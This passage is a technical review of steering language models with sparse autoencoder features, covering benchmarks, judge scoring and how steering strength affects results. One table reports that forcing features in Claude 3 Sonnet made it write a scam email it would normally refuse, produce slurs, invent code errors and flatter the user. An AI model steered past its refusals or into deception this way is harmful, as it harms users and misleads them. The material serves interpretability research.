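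The one-unit push was very small for Gemma. Chalnev and colleagues' London vector worked best at a strength of 100 at the same layer of the same model. Side effects measured at one unit may not predict those at strengths that visibly change the text, because many more later atoms could cross their thresholds at those strengths.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses derivatives to divide a steering effect among the atoms of a later layer. For each atom, it multiplies the change in the atom's code value per unit of steering strength by the change in the target output per unit of that code value. If these are 0.5 and 0.4, the atom contributes 0.2 to the effect. The products for a layer add up to the total effect, minus whatever passes through the reconstruction error. An atom that is inactive at the current strength contributes zero, even if slightly stronger steering would activate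 it.

Some researchers combine many such links into a graph of how a model produces an answer, as *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) does with SAE atoms. They usually check the graph by changing one atom and seeing whether the others respond as predicted, but success on a direct link can be almost automatic. If the experimenter keeps the outputs of the layers in between fixed, the change in the second atom's pre-activation is roughly the size of the push multiplied by the dot product of the first atom's direction with the second atom's encoder weights. The researcher may have found the link using this same calculation. It is more informative to check effects further along the graph, such as whether a third atom and the final answer also change as predicted.

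### Whether an atom has one consistent effect

Both y and Duan's count average over many contexts, which can hide differences in the effect between contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* investigates this with Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, which ablates the same atom in up to 64 contexts where it fires and records the change in all the logits each time. The score for a single consistent effect is the average cosine between pairs of these changes. It is 1 if removing the atom always moves the logits in the same direction.

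The paper applies the method to three SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The atoms in the first group were selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough usable contexts, only 25 had a single consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, mostly confined to a few directions. The atoms in the second group fire reliably while the model copies a word, applies a rule or translates. Only 3 of these 239 selections had a consistent direction.

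The atoms in the second group still mattered. Removing nine of them together from one SAE cut accuracy on a word-classification task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similarly active sets of nine left it at 93.6% on average. An atom that helps the model copy a word has to raise "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so the direction of its effect on the logits must change with the prompt.

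This makes steering with a fixed vector look less reliable, but logits describe an effect in great detail. The month atom might raise "1" in one context and "2" in another, and this analysis could count those as different effects even though both digits begin a year. Atoms that represent years could capture what the two effects have in common. The selection is also broad, and many of the 12,900 atoms it includes, out of roughly 65,000 in one SAE, may have little to do with countries. The analysis removes atoms that are already firing, so forcing silent atoms on could have more or less consistent effects.

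### Blind spots of the measuring dictionary

When the same SAE supplies both the atom and the measurement, a gap in the dictionary can affect both. If the SAE has no atom for sarcasm, a vector that makes the model sarcastic may produce only small changes scattered across other atoms. Chalnev and colleagues found such a gap in Gemma-2-9B, where the SAE had no atom that fired only on London, so they used a mixture of three atoms, for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. Their method can target only features that the measuring SAE represents, and some features are so rare that they may hardly appear in the sample of texts.

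An atom for a feature can also exist but fail to fire when the feature is present. Atom 78 in Bal's toy model produces feature 8 when forced to a negative value, but its encoder gives zero when feature 8 is present. If the same thing happened in a language model and no other atom detected the feature, forcing the atom would change the text but not y. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that forcing the atom had no effect, when its encoder had only failed to detect the feature.

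Using a second SAE to measure the effect helps only if its failures differ from those of the first. Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* argues that an SAE works only to the extent that the features in the data are arranged as its encoder assumes. Two SAEs with the same selection rule may therefore miss the same features, even if one is much larger. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* discusses features arranged along curves or surfaces, where each atom captures only part of the structure. A push along such a curve might lower one atom's activation and raise its neighbour's, which would suggest two separate effects unless the entries of y were read as a group, where they could reveal a single movement.

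Comparing the reconstruction error on steered and unsteered texts is a partial check. If the error is much larger on the steered texts, they probably contain something the dictionary represents poorly. The check would still miss a feature that other atoms happen to reconstruct well.

Generating text removes one kind of circularity, because the encoder never receives the steering vector, but it doesn't make the encoder better at detecting the target feature. The experimenter therefore also needs a measure that doesn't use the dictionary, such as the judge's ratings of the London texts. Those ratings are separate evidence that the targeted vector made the model write about London, and not merely produce text on which the London atom fires.

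## Benchmarks in which a judge rates the steered text

Chalnev and colleagues had a language model rate steered texts for London. This method requires neither a list of target words nor a dictionary. *AxBench*, published in January 2025, applied it to 2,000 concepts and found that SAE atoms steered far worse than a simple prompt. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied that atoms chosen and labelled differently steer several times better.

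### How the score works

*AxBench* takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website of automatically written labels for SAE atoms. It has 500 concepts for each of four layers in two instruction-tuned models: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The concepts include rental services and their equipment, layout attributes in interface design, and terms related to "root" in mathematics.

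For each concept, the steered model answers ten everyday instructions, such as a request to explain natural selection. It writes up to 128 tokens at each of 14 strengths, which are multiples of the atom's largest code value. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

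score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 score 0, because the harmonic mean approaches zero as any one of its terms does, whereas their ordinary mean is 1.33. Five of the instructions are used to choose the best steering strength for each concept, and the other five are used to calculate the reported score.

The judge rates concept, instruction and fluency separately because, when asked for one overall rating in a single prompt, it usually ignored a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. Without the fluency rating, a model could score well by producing fragments related to both the concept and the instruction.

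A text can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so a mean of 0.165, for example, implies that between 8% and 16.5% of the texts had no zero among their three ratings.

### Scores for atoms and for other methods

| Method | How it works | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | a language model writes a prompt that asks for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | trains small edits to the activations | 0.741 |
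| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | trains all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | trains small additions to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | learns one direction that both detects and produces the concept | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 |
| Labelled atom | adds the direction of the atom that has the label | 0.165 |
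| Best-detecting atom | adds the direction of the atom that best separates examples of the concept | 0.157 |

The trained methods and the difference of means learned from examples that a language model wrote to fit the atom's label, which gives them an advantage unrelated to steering. If the label misdescribes the atom, ReFT-r1 still learns the concept in the label, while the atom is tested on a concept it never represented. *AxBench* acknowledges that the labels are often skewed towards individual tokens and that this partly explains the atoms' poor results.

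Mislabelling may not be the whole problem, because the atoms that were best at detecting concepts steered no better than the labelled atoms. The best-detecting atoms scored 0.917 on a detection test, compared with 0.695 for the labelled atoms, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least in these texts, an atom could respond reliably to a concept without making the model write well about it.

None of the methods compared forces a random atom on, and the score does not subtract the rating of an unsteered answer. The score therefore measures the quality of the steered text, not the rise in the target feature. Unsteered text could score well on a vague concept such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities".

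### The clamping ablation

Adding the atom's direction produced the score of 0.165. Clamping scored 0.088 and minimum clamping scored 0.090. The gap between adding and clamping was larger in Gemma-2-2B, where clamping scored 0.063 and 0.061 at the two layers, against 0.177 and 0.151 for adding. In Gemma-2-9B, clamping scored 0.126 and 0.120, against 0.191 and 0.140 for adding.

This large difference is surprising because all three operations are identical when the atom is inactive. *AxBench* also reports, oddly, that clamping to small values affected the model much as clamping to large ones did. The formula problem described earlier could explain both results, since it would keep the push large even at small forced values and make it vary from token to token. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp using the code value and get much better scores, so the ablation is weak evidence against clamping itself.

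### Labelling atoms from forum tags

Jørgensen and Hansen tested layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 atoms. Instead of Neuronpedia's labels, they used the Stack Exchange tags described earlier, from eleven forums on subjects from cooking to law. Their calibrated F1 score is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN),  w = [(1 − π₀)/π₀] · [π/(1 − π)]

TP is the number of tagged posts on which the atom counts as firing, FN is the number of tagged posts it misses, and FP is the number of untagged posts on which it fires. π is the true share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a reference share that is the same for every tag. In ordinary F1, w is 1.

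The atom in the earlier baseball example had an ordinary F1 of 0.64. If the forum has 10,000 posts, 100 of them tagged, the atom fires on 90% of the tagged posts and 0.91% of the others. If 1,000 posts were tagged and both rates stayed the same, its ordinary F1 would be 0.91, even though the atom would be no more reliable. With π₀ = 0.001, the value Jørgensen and Hansen chose, the calibrated score is 0.16 in both cases.

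Such a small π₀ penalises false positives heavily. This favours atoms that fire on a large share of a post's tokens, which helps separate the post's main subject from things it mentions in passing. For example, a post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without having "Europe" as a tag.

After scoring the matches, they dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and atoms with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best remaining pairs. They used each atom to steer answers to 20 instructions at 20 forced values, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25. To avoid choosing a value and reporting its score on the same answers, they used cross-validation, picking each atom's best value on three quarters of the instructions and scoring it on the remaining quarter, over many splits.

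On several forums, the atoms scored about as well as the LoRA reference from *AxBench*, which scored 0.60 and 0.58 at the benchmark's two sites in this model. Neuronpedia's atoms had scored 0.19 and 0.14 at the same sites. Prompting still did better overall, but most of its lead on the concept rating disappeared. Jørgensen and Hansen had tuned their settings on layer 32 and seven of the forums, leaving layer 17 and the other four forums as a check. However, they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with SAEs from another collection.

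### Where the gain came from

Easier concepts explain part of the improvement. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands simple labels better. "Baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a long description of a coding pattern. But the atoms gained more than prompting did on the concept rating, so easier concepts cannot explain the whole improvement.

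The atoms that Jørgensen and Hansen's method selected also steered better than random ones when both groups had their original Neuronpedia labels. This advantage remained without the output-score filter, and removing the filter reduced performance only slightly overall. The selected atoms were easier to steer with perhaps because they represent popular subjects. The minimum of 50 posts per tag favours such subjects, and an SAE is more likely to learn a separate atom for a topic that is common in its training text.

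The contribution of the better labels is harder to isolate, because that would require scoring the same atoms under both sets of labels. Even then, a short tag may be easier for the judge to recognise. Calibration may matter less than the formula implies, because ordinary F1 also worked well in a later run. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect it did so because they had raised the minimum number of posts from 20 to 50.

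Jørgensen and Hansen also say that they choose a separate strength for each atom, whereas *AxBench* uses one strength for all atoms. But *AxBench* reports selecting the strength independently for every concept. The clearer difference is the amount of data, since a strength chosen using five instructions is much noisier than one chosen using fifteen. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random atoms with Neuronpedia labels and got results largely consistent with the benchmark's, which suggests that their way of choosing strengths did not produce most of the gain.

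The two sets of results are compatible because they describe different atoms. *AxBench* samples from a dictionary's labels, and the typical atom it tests steers poorly. The reply examines the best matches to a list of familiar subjects, and many of those steer well. A clear-sounding label is not enough to show that a particular atom belongs to the second group.

### Errors by the judge

Jørgensen and Hansen found steered texts in which the concept seems obvious but the judge rated it 0. Forcing on an atom for ornithology made the model describe Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows. An atom for athletic training made it draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the technical term for muscle growth. An atom for Spain produced a Spanish comment in a piece of code.

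Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, a single mistaken rating of 0 like this can reduce a successful output's score to 0. The judge rated the bird biography 1 for both fluency and relevance, so a concept rating of 2 would have raised its overall score from 0 to 1.2. The "hypertrophy" drawing would have scored 0 anyway, because its fluency rating was also 0.

These examples do not show how often the judge is wrong. In a small trial by Jørgensen and Hansen, Danish students tended to be more generous than GPT-4o-mini on some of the ratings. The trial found no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another, but the sample was too small to rule this out. A judge that misses indirect references could put atoms at a disadvantage, because an atom may make a text mention finches repeatedly without producing the word "ornithology", whereas a prompted model has seen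 the concept's name and can use it.

One example in *AxBench* looks like an error in the other direction. The model was asked about natural selection and steered towards enjoyable experiences, and it wrote only about picnics, laughter and joy. The printed ratings are 0 for the concept and 2 for relevance to the instruction. The preceding example has the same three ratings, so they may have been copied by mistake.

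### What a low score can mean

A low overall score means that, for the given atom, label and strength, the steered text did not meet all three of the judge's criteria. Several faults can cause this, and reading the texts often reveals which one.

| Possible cause | What the texts or further tests would show |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | the steered texts share some other subject, which also appears in the texts that activate the atom |
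| The atom tracks the feature only in the input | the label predicts when the atom fires, but the steered texts share a different subject or none |
| Forced value too small | the texts barely differ from unsteered ones, and a larger value brings out the concept |
| Forced value too large | relevance and fluency collapse, and a smaller value does better |
| Judge error | a human reader finds the concept |
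| The atom does not drive the feature | the concept does not increase at any reasonable strength, although other directions can produce it |

Only the last row and some cases in the second row count against the claim that forcing the atom on produces the labelled feature. The month atom described in the previous section would score badly if the judge looked for months, even though it consistently makes the model write years. A single averaged score cannot rule out the other explanations for a low result, so it is not enough to conclude that an atom does not drive a feature.

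*AxBench* can add to the problem by selecting the steering strength with the highest overall score, which excludes a stronger setting that makes the concept unmistakable but takes the answer off topic. The concept ratings at all strengths are better evidence about the atom.

### Beating a prompt and driving a feature

When Jørgensen and Hansen forced on an atom for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge rated the concept 2, fluency 1 and relevance 0, so the overall score was 0, even though the answer is very strong evidence that the atom makes the model write about China.

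A prompted model can include a concept where it fits, for example by answering the question first and then adding a sentence about China, because it was trained to follow several instructions at once. Clamping affects every token regardless of the question. Even so, a model steered with an atom can sometimes both answer the question and include the concept. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model with an atom for alcohol forced on gave the correct answer, then advised the reader to drink responsibly. This response scored 1.5.

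Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and say it is less useful in products than in research. A product builder needs to know whether forcing an atom on works better than a prompt. For checking an atom's label, the relevant comparisons are with the unsteered model and with other atoms forced on equally hard. If an atom raised the share of texts about China from 1% to 50%, it would clearly drive that feature, even if a prompt could raise the share to 95%.

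Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They say strong evidence for task control requires comparison with well-matched alternative methods and tests of robustness and side effects. Showing that an atom plays a role in the model's own computation requires other tests, such as ruling out alternative pathways to the same output. An atom can be useful for control even if the explanation of what it does inside the model is wrong.

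These benchmarks also make it hard to tell whether the SAE is the reason another method scores higher. On CLaS-Bench, which tests steering Llama-3.1-8B to answer in a chosen language, a difference of means scored 84.5 when computed from activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE codes. But the two versions used different layers and had different sets of layers to choose from. The comparison therefore favours the activation-based procedure as a whole, without isolating the effect of the SAE.

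### Linguistic atoms, judged against random ones

In *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for atoms in Llama-3.1-8B that fire on linguistic features such as the past tense, similes and politeness. To find them, they compared sentences containing a feature with altered versions that lacked it. They then forced five atoms to a value of 10, one at a time, and GPT-4o judged whether the feature had become more prominent than in the unsteered output. They did the same with random atoms from the same layer, a control that *AxBench* lacks.

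| Feature | Matched atom: feature increased | Random atoms: feature increased |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% | 4% |
| Linking verbs | 52% | 24% |
| Causality | 32% | 20% |
| Simile | 72% | 52% |
| Politeness | 60% | 32% |

Similes have the highest success rate, but random atoms also appeared to increase them in about half of the trials. Jing and colleagues therefore subtract the success rate for random atoms from each feature's success rate, then divide by the largest difference possible. For politeness, this is (0.60 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.32), or 0.41.

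The paper reports 50 trials per feature, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which would be very unlikely with 50 trials and is inevitable with 25. With only 25 trials, even the 28-point gaps for linking verbs and politeness would each be only borderline statistically significant. Averaged over all five features, the rates are 46% and 26%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such atoms tend to have the expected effect than that any particular atom does.

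The past-tense atom perfectly separated sentences in the past tense from those that weren't, yet forcing it on rarely made the output use the past tense more. The atom may only detect the past tense in the input, without influencing the output. Jing and colleagues also forced every atom to the same value, 10, which may have been too small for this one.

Setting the atoms to zero had less effect. Success rates averaged 46% for the matched atoms and 38% for random ones, though the random atoms did better for similes. Jing and colleagues suggest that other atoms compensate when one is set to zero.

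Jing and colleagues used a language model as the judge because human evaluators could not easily see the effect of changing a single atom. This makes the judge's reliability especially important, and damaged text seems to distort its ratings. As more atoms were changed at once, the ratings showed fewer increases in the feature and more decreases, with random atoms as well as matched ones. A decline in a text's general quality can therefore look like the loss of a particular feature. Humans also make mistakes when interpreting steered text. Jing and colleagues give "It's an icy haze" as an example of a simile produced by steering, but it is a metaphor.

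### Whether more interpretable atoms steer better

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable dictionaries are also better for steering. They compared 90 SAEs for three language models, with five designs and six sparsity levels. Their interpretability score measures how accurately a language model predicts from an atom's description which new texts will activate that atom. They measured steering with the *AxBench* score on 100 atoms from each SAE.

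The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs is also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 atoms firing per token, and close to zero or negative among those with 520 or more. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found that sparsity made little difference to steering with the atoms they selected.

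These correlations compare whole dictionaries, so they do not show whether the more interpretable atoms within one dictionary steer better, which an experimenter needs to know when choosing an atom.

Wang and colleagues then selected atoms by how much each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. They take the k most likely tokens and compute

C = −(1/k) Σ log p

with and without the atom amplified, then keep the atoms with the largest change in either direction. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over selection by output score. The paper describes a lower C as higher confidence, but that is not always so. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 give C = 1.04, while the more confident 0.9 and 0.05 give 1.55. The selection still works because it ignores the sign of the change.

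After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective atoms. According to their outline of the procedure, however, this second comparison used the improvement from selection, not the steering score itself. An SAE that already steers well has less room to improve, so interpretability could still correlate with final performance even if it doesn't correlate with improvement.

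### Steered text as a treatment in an experiment

Side effects matter even more when researchers use steered text to study how readers respond. A social scientist might want to know whether a certain way of speaking makes comments at a council meeting seem more civil. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating versions of each comment with an SAE atom at different strengths and comparing readers' responses.

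One benchmark adds the atom's direction in proportion to the activation's norm and adds back the autoencoder's reconstruction error. A language model rates each text's coherence from 0 to 3. The benchmark measures the feature's intensity without a judge, as the average cosine between the activations and the atom's direction. It ranks atoms by multiplying average coherence by a measure of how strongly and steadily intensity responds to steering. Atoms from middle layers scored highest in all three models tested. Because intensity is measured against the atom's own direction, a high value does not prove that readers would notice the feature named in the label.

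Suppose that forcing a politeness atom on makes comments more polite, which raises their civility rating by 1 point, but also makes them longer, which adds another 0.5. The total increase of 1.5 points correctly estimates the effect of forcing the atom on, but overstates the effect of politeness.

The usual remedy is to compare texts that differ only in politeness, using an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises a text. But a good embedding also encodes politeness and predicts almost perfectly which texts are polite, so the polite texts have no comparable less polite ones. Feldman and colleagues therefore predict each number in the embedding from politeness, subtract the prediction, and control only for the remainder. They prove that the bias is then at most 2Lδ, where δ is an upper bound on how much the polite and less polite texts still differ in other respects after the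 adjustment, and L is how sensitive the outcome is to those differences.

The bound is useful only if δ is small, which the adjustment does not guarantee. If steering lengthens every text, subtracting the part of the controls that the treatment predicts also removes the difference in length from them. In a linear model, controls that are uncorrelated with the treatment do not change its estimated effect, so the estimated effect of politeness would still include the extra 0.5.

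Feldman and colleagues generated 607,500 texts and found that the adjustment greatly reduced error compared with using the full embeddings. The texts were real model outputs, but they simulated the responses from the adjusted embeddings, with a known average effect of 5. This favours the method that uses the same embeddings as controls. An experiment with human readers would be a harder test, especially for an atom whose side effects always accompany the feature.

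## How the effect changes with the size and sign of the forced value

A forcing test that fails at one value can succeed at another. In language models, small values often leave the text unchanged and large ones make it incoherent, and the usable range differs from atom to atom. Forcing an atom to a negative value can suppress its feature or produce an opposite one. An experimenter therefore needs to know what range of values to try before calling an atom write-inert, and how far a successful value is from the atom's values in ordinary text.

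### Multiples of the natural maximum in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues measure the forced value in multiples of the atom's maximum activation on the SAE's training text, so an atom stays between 0 and 1 on ordinary text. They usually tried values from −10 to 10 and found that interesting effects typically required going outside the 0 to 1 range, though how far varied between atoms. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model usually produced nonsense, such as repeating the same token.

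Their best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge atom. At 10 times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a model steered this way for about a day in May 2024. Other atoms worked at anything from 2 to 20 times their maximum:

| Atom | Multiple of maximum | Effect on Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Internal conflict | 2 | admits that it cannot forget a word on request, and repeats the word |
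| Errors in code | 3 | invents an error message for correct code |
| Functions that add | 5 | treats a function that multiplies as one that adds |
| Excessive praise | 5 | hails "Stop and smell the roses" as the user's own brilliant saying |
| Scam emails | 10 | writes an email asking for $1,000,000, which it would normally refuse to do |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | alternates between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

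These demonstrations were hand-picked, so the multiples are values that worked, not necessarily the smallest that would have. The addition atom gives the clearest result, because arithmetic has a right answer. The prompt defined a function that multiplies its two inputs, and Claude had to give its output for 1 and 2. With the atom forced on, Claude answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returns the sum. Damage to the model's reasoning could also have caused a wrong answer, but it would seldom have produced both the sum and a matching explanation.

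Templeton and colleagues compare the hatred example to forcing the model to do something it was trained to resist strongly. If an atom needs a large forced value, the cause may be this trained resistance in that conversation rather than a weak response to the atom in the later layers. Repeating the test on a prompt that doesn't trigger this resistance would help separate the two explanations.

Steering strength alone does not explain the effects. In seven cases where an atom had worked, Templeton and colleagues built a comparison vector by subtracting the activations on one or two examples without the feature from those on one or two examples with it, then tuned its strength by hand. This vector matched the atom in two cases and failed to steer the model usefully in the other five, so steering strongly in a related direction was often not enough. However, the comparison favours the atoms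 because it includes only cases where they had already worked, and because one or two examples make a poor vector.

The maximum is also an awkward unit because it tends to grow with the size of the sample. The SAE's training text contained none of the formatted dialogues that Claude normally handles, so an atom for some feature of dialogue might exceed its recorded maximum in everyday use. The same multiple also forces different values on different atoms. Ten times the maximum is 50 for an atom whose maximum is 5, and 300 for one whose maximum is 30.

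### What an effect outside the natural range shows

Templeton and colleagues suspect that a single atom needs such large values because related atoms are normally active together, and forcing on only one leaves out whatever the others would have contributed. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active atoms stand for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks.

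Suppose, for example, that the later layers detect the bridge along a direction r, and that all five atoms have a cosine of 0.5 with r and a maximum of 10. When all five are at their maximum, they add 25 units along r. One atom at its maximum adds 5, so it would have to reach 50, five times its maximum, to add 25 by itself. A forced value far outside the atom's range can therefore give the later layers a signal within their normal range.

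However, the single atom causes more unrelated change for the same bridge signal. At its maximum, each atom also adds 8.7 units at right angles to r. If these additions are perpendicular to each other, those of the five atoms combine to 19 units, less than half the 43 units that the single atom adds when forced to 50.

An atom that changes the target feature when forced to ten times its maximum may still have no effect at the values it takes in ordinary text. To test this, an experimenter can ablate the atom where it fires, and can also measure logits while clamping it to values between zero and its maximum. If the target's logit rises steadily up to the maximum and on to five times the maximum, the effect at ten times is probably a larger version of the ordinary one. If the logit does not change below three times the maximum, the later layers may be responding to something that the atom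 never causes in normal use.

Forcing an atom to different values may test different labels, even within its natural range. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge atom are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. The label describes the strongest activations, so forcing the atom to a fifth of its maximum might reasonably produce text about sightseeing.

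### Why the usable range can be narrow

An atom's effect on the text can appear suddenly even when its effect on the logits is steady. Suppose that a word has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step, and that each unit of forced value raises its logit by 0.5 relative to all the others. If the steps are independent, a text of 30 tokens would look like this:

| Forced value | Probability at each token | Average uses in 30 tokens |
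|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 15 | 15% | 5 |
| 20 | 69% | 21 |

At a forced value of 5, a reader would notice no effect, and at 20 the word makes up most of the text. Only values from about 10 to 15 give readable text that mentions the feature. The logit rises by 2.5 with each row, so an abrupt change in the text is not evidence of a threshold inside the model. A word that is more likely before steering needs a smaller forced value, which is one reason the best value changes with the prompt.

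The right steering strength for an Eiffel Tower atom in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct differs between prompts. The atom's largest recorded code value is 4.77. When a user asks the model who it is, adding 8 units of the atom's direction makes the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and adding 11 produces repetitive gibberish. When the user asks for business ideas, adding 8 units has no obvious effect, and adding 11 leads to a clear mention of the tower.

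Over many prompts, the best strength for this atom is about half the typical norm of the layer's activations, or roughly twice the atom's maximum. If the original activation is orthogonal to the atom, steering at this strength gives it a cosine of 0.45 with the atom. Templeton and colleagues used 10 times the maximum for the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Here, that would be about 48 units, or three times the norm, and this model breaks down at around 20 units. The two results can both hold because an atom's maximum can be a large or small fraction of the activation norm. Anthropic did not publish Claude 3 Sonnet's size, so readers cannot convert the multiples used on that model into fractions of the norm.

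Clamping the Eiffel Tower atom puts the tower into more answers than adding the same amount does, with no loss of fluency. *AxBench* found the reverse, with clamping scoring about half as high as adding. The two operations differ only when the text already activates the atom, because adding then pushes the activation above the chosen strength while clamping holds it there. When the usable range of strengths is narrow, that difference could determine whether the text stays coherent.

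The *AxBench* ranking of the two operations is doubtful because its formula may be faulty and because Jørgensen and Hansen obtained good results with clamping. But evidence from one well-studied atom cannot outweigh a benchmark of 2,000 concepts, so it is safest to treat the choice as unsettled and to tune the strength separately for each operation.

The Eiffel Tower experiment also partly tests the idea that atoms work in groups. Steering with eight Eiffel Tower atoms from four layers, with jointly tuned strengths, gave only slightly better answers than steering with one. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the atoms may have duplicated each other across layers, and a noisy score makes eight strengths hard to tune. A cleaner test would take the atoms that fire together in a single layer and force each one to its natural value.

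### Letting the strength fade as the model writes

A constant push acts on every token, including those after the feature has appeared, and this encourages repetition. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tried starting with a strong push and letting it fade. At generation step t, the strength is

α_t = α · (1 / (1 + ωt))^k

where α is the initial strength, ω sets how soon the decline begins to matter, and k sets how steep it is. With k = 0, the strength is constant. With an initial strength of 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, which are among the values that Xie used, the strengths are:

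| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 400 | 119 | 50 | 15 | 3 |

After each push, Xie rescales the activation to its original length. Xie chose atoms from Google's Gemma 2 models that were among the most active at the end of prompts with worked solutions to math problems, but not at the end of plain prompts. The steered models received only the plain problem.

At a constant strength of 600, Gemma-2-2B answered with "Since Since Since" and solved almost nothing. A constant strength of 200 preserved some accuracy. When the strength faded, steering with one atom raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 5.8% to 18.9%. Xie found that fading exponents of 1 and 2 did worse than 3 and 4, so steering worked best when it faded quickly. The accuracies reported for the best exponents in the 9B model are identical to its final results, so Xie may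 have chosen the exponents using the same problems that produced those results.

Starting the answer with the word "Since", without steering, gave 18.4% accuracy, which was six fewer correct answers than steering with the atom on the 1,319 test problems. In Gemma-2-9B, steering with a different atom gave 52.2%, while starting the answer with "to" gave 51.6%. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt gave much higher accuracy in both models, at 27.3% and 69.7%.

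Xie concludes that the atom works much like an extra guiding word. This fits the decline in strength, since most of the steering is applied to the first two or three tokens, and the model then continues from what it has written. The result is good evidence that the atom can make the model open its answer in a certain way, but weak evidence that it drives reasoning, because the opening word alone can account for nearly all the gain. Any experiment that lets the strength fade needs Xie's control, an unsteered model whose answer starts with the same words.

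A fading push suits features that only need to be started. A feature that must be present in every word may need a constant push, which Xie used to make Gemma-2-9B write entirely in capital or small letters. Forcing one atom on produced capitals in 81.6% of answers, compared with 70.1% when the model was asked directly for capitals and 0% with neither. The atom's automatic label describes rules and restrictions in user agreements, which are often written in capitals. An atom labelled as audio production produced small letters in 91.1% of answers, though the link between its label and small letters is less clear. Forcing random atoms on at the same strength would show whether small letters are specific to this atom or a common response to a strong push.

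### How much force an atom needs

Searching for a usable strength takes many runs for every atom. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether the SAE's decoder directions alone can predict how hard an atom is to steer with. Their measure of difficulty is α*, the smallest coefficient at which adding the atom's direction raises the share of refused requests by at least 10 percentage points:

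α*(f) = min{α : B(α, f) − B(0) ≥ 0.10}

B is the refusal rate over 100 prompts from SALADBench, a collection of requests that test a model's safety. Khan and colleagues tried coefficients of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. For an atom that never reached the threshold, they recorded only that α* exceeds 20.

They first selected up to 300 atoms that fire more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then dropped those whose direction hardly changed the model's next-token probabilities. For each remaining atom, they calculated the neighbour density, the mean cosine between its direction and the 50 closest directions in the dictionary. A high density means the atom lies in a crowded part of the dictionary. The table gives the rank correlation between density and α*, leaving out atoms that never reached the threshold. A negative correlation means crowded atoms tend to need less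 force.

| Model and layer | Atoms tested | Never reached the threshold | Mean α* of the rest | Rank correlation with density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 100 | 12% | 3.39 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 (larger SAE) | 100 | 11% | 3.39 | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 22 | 100 | 27% | 3.84 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 75 | 3% | 4.25 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 36 | 100 | 46% | 4.83 | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 300 | 0% | 6.11 | −0.188 |
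| Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 300 | 0% | 6.71 | −0.220 |

The correlation is negative in every row, and none is likely to be due to chance. Khan and colleagues excluded layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B from their main analysis because steering there made so much of the text incoherent. The correlation in that layer was close to zero.

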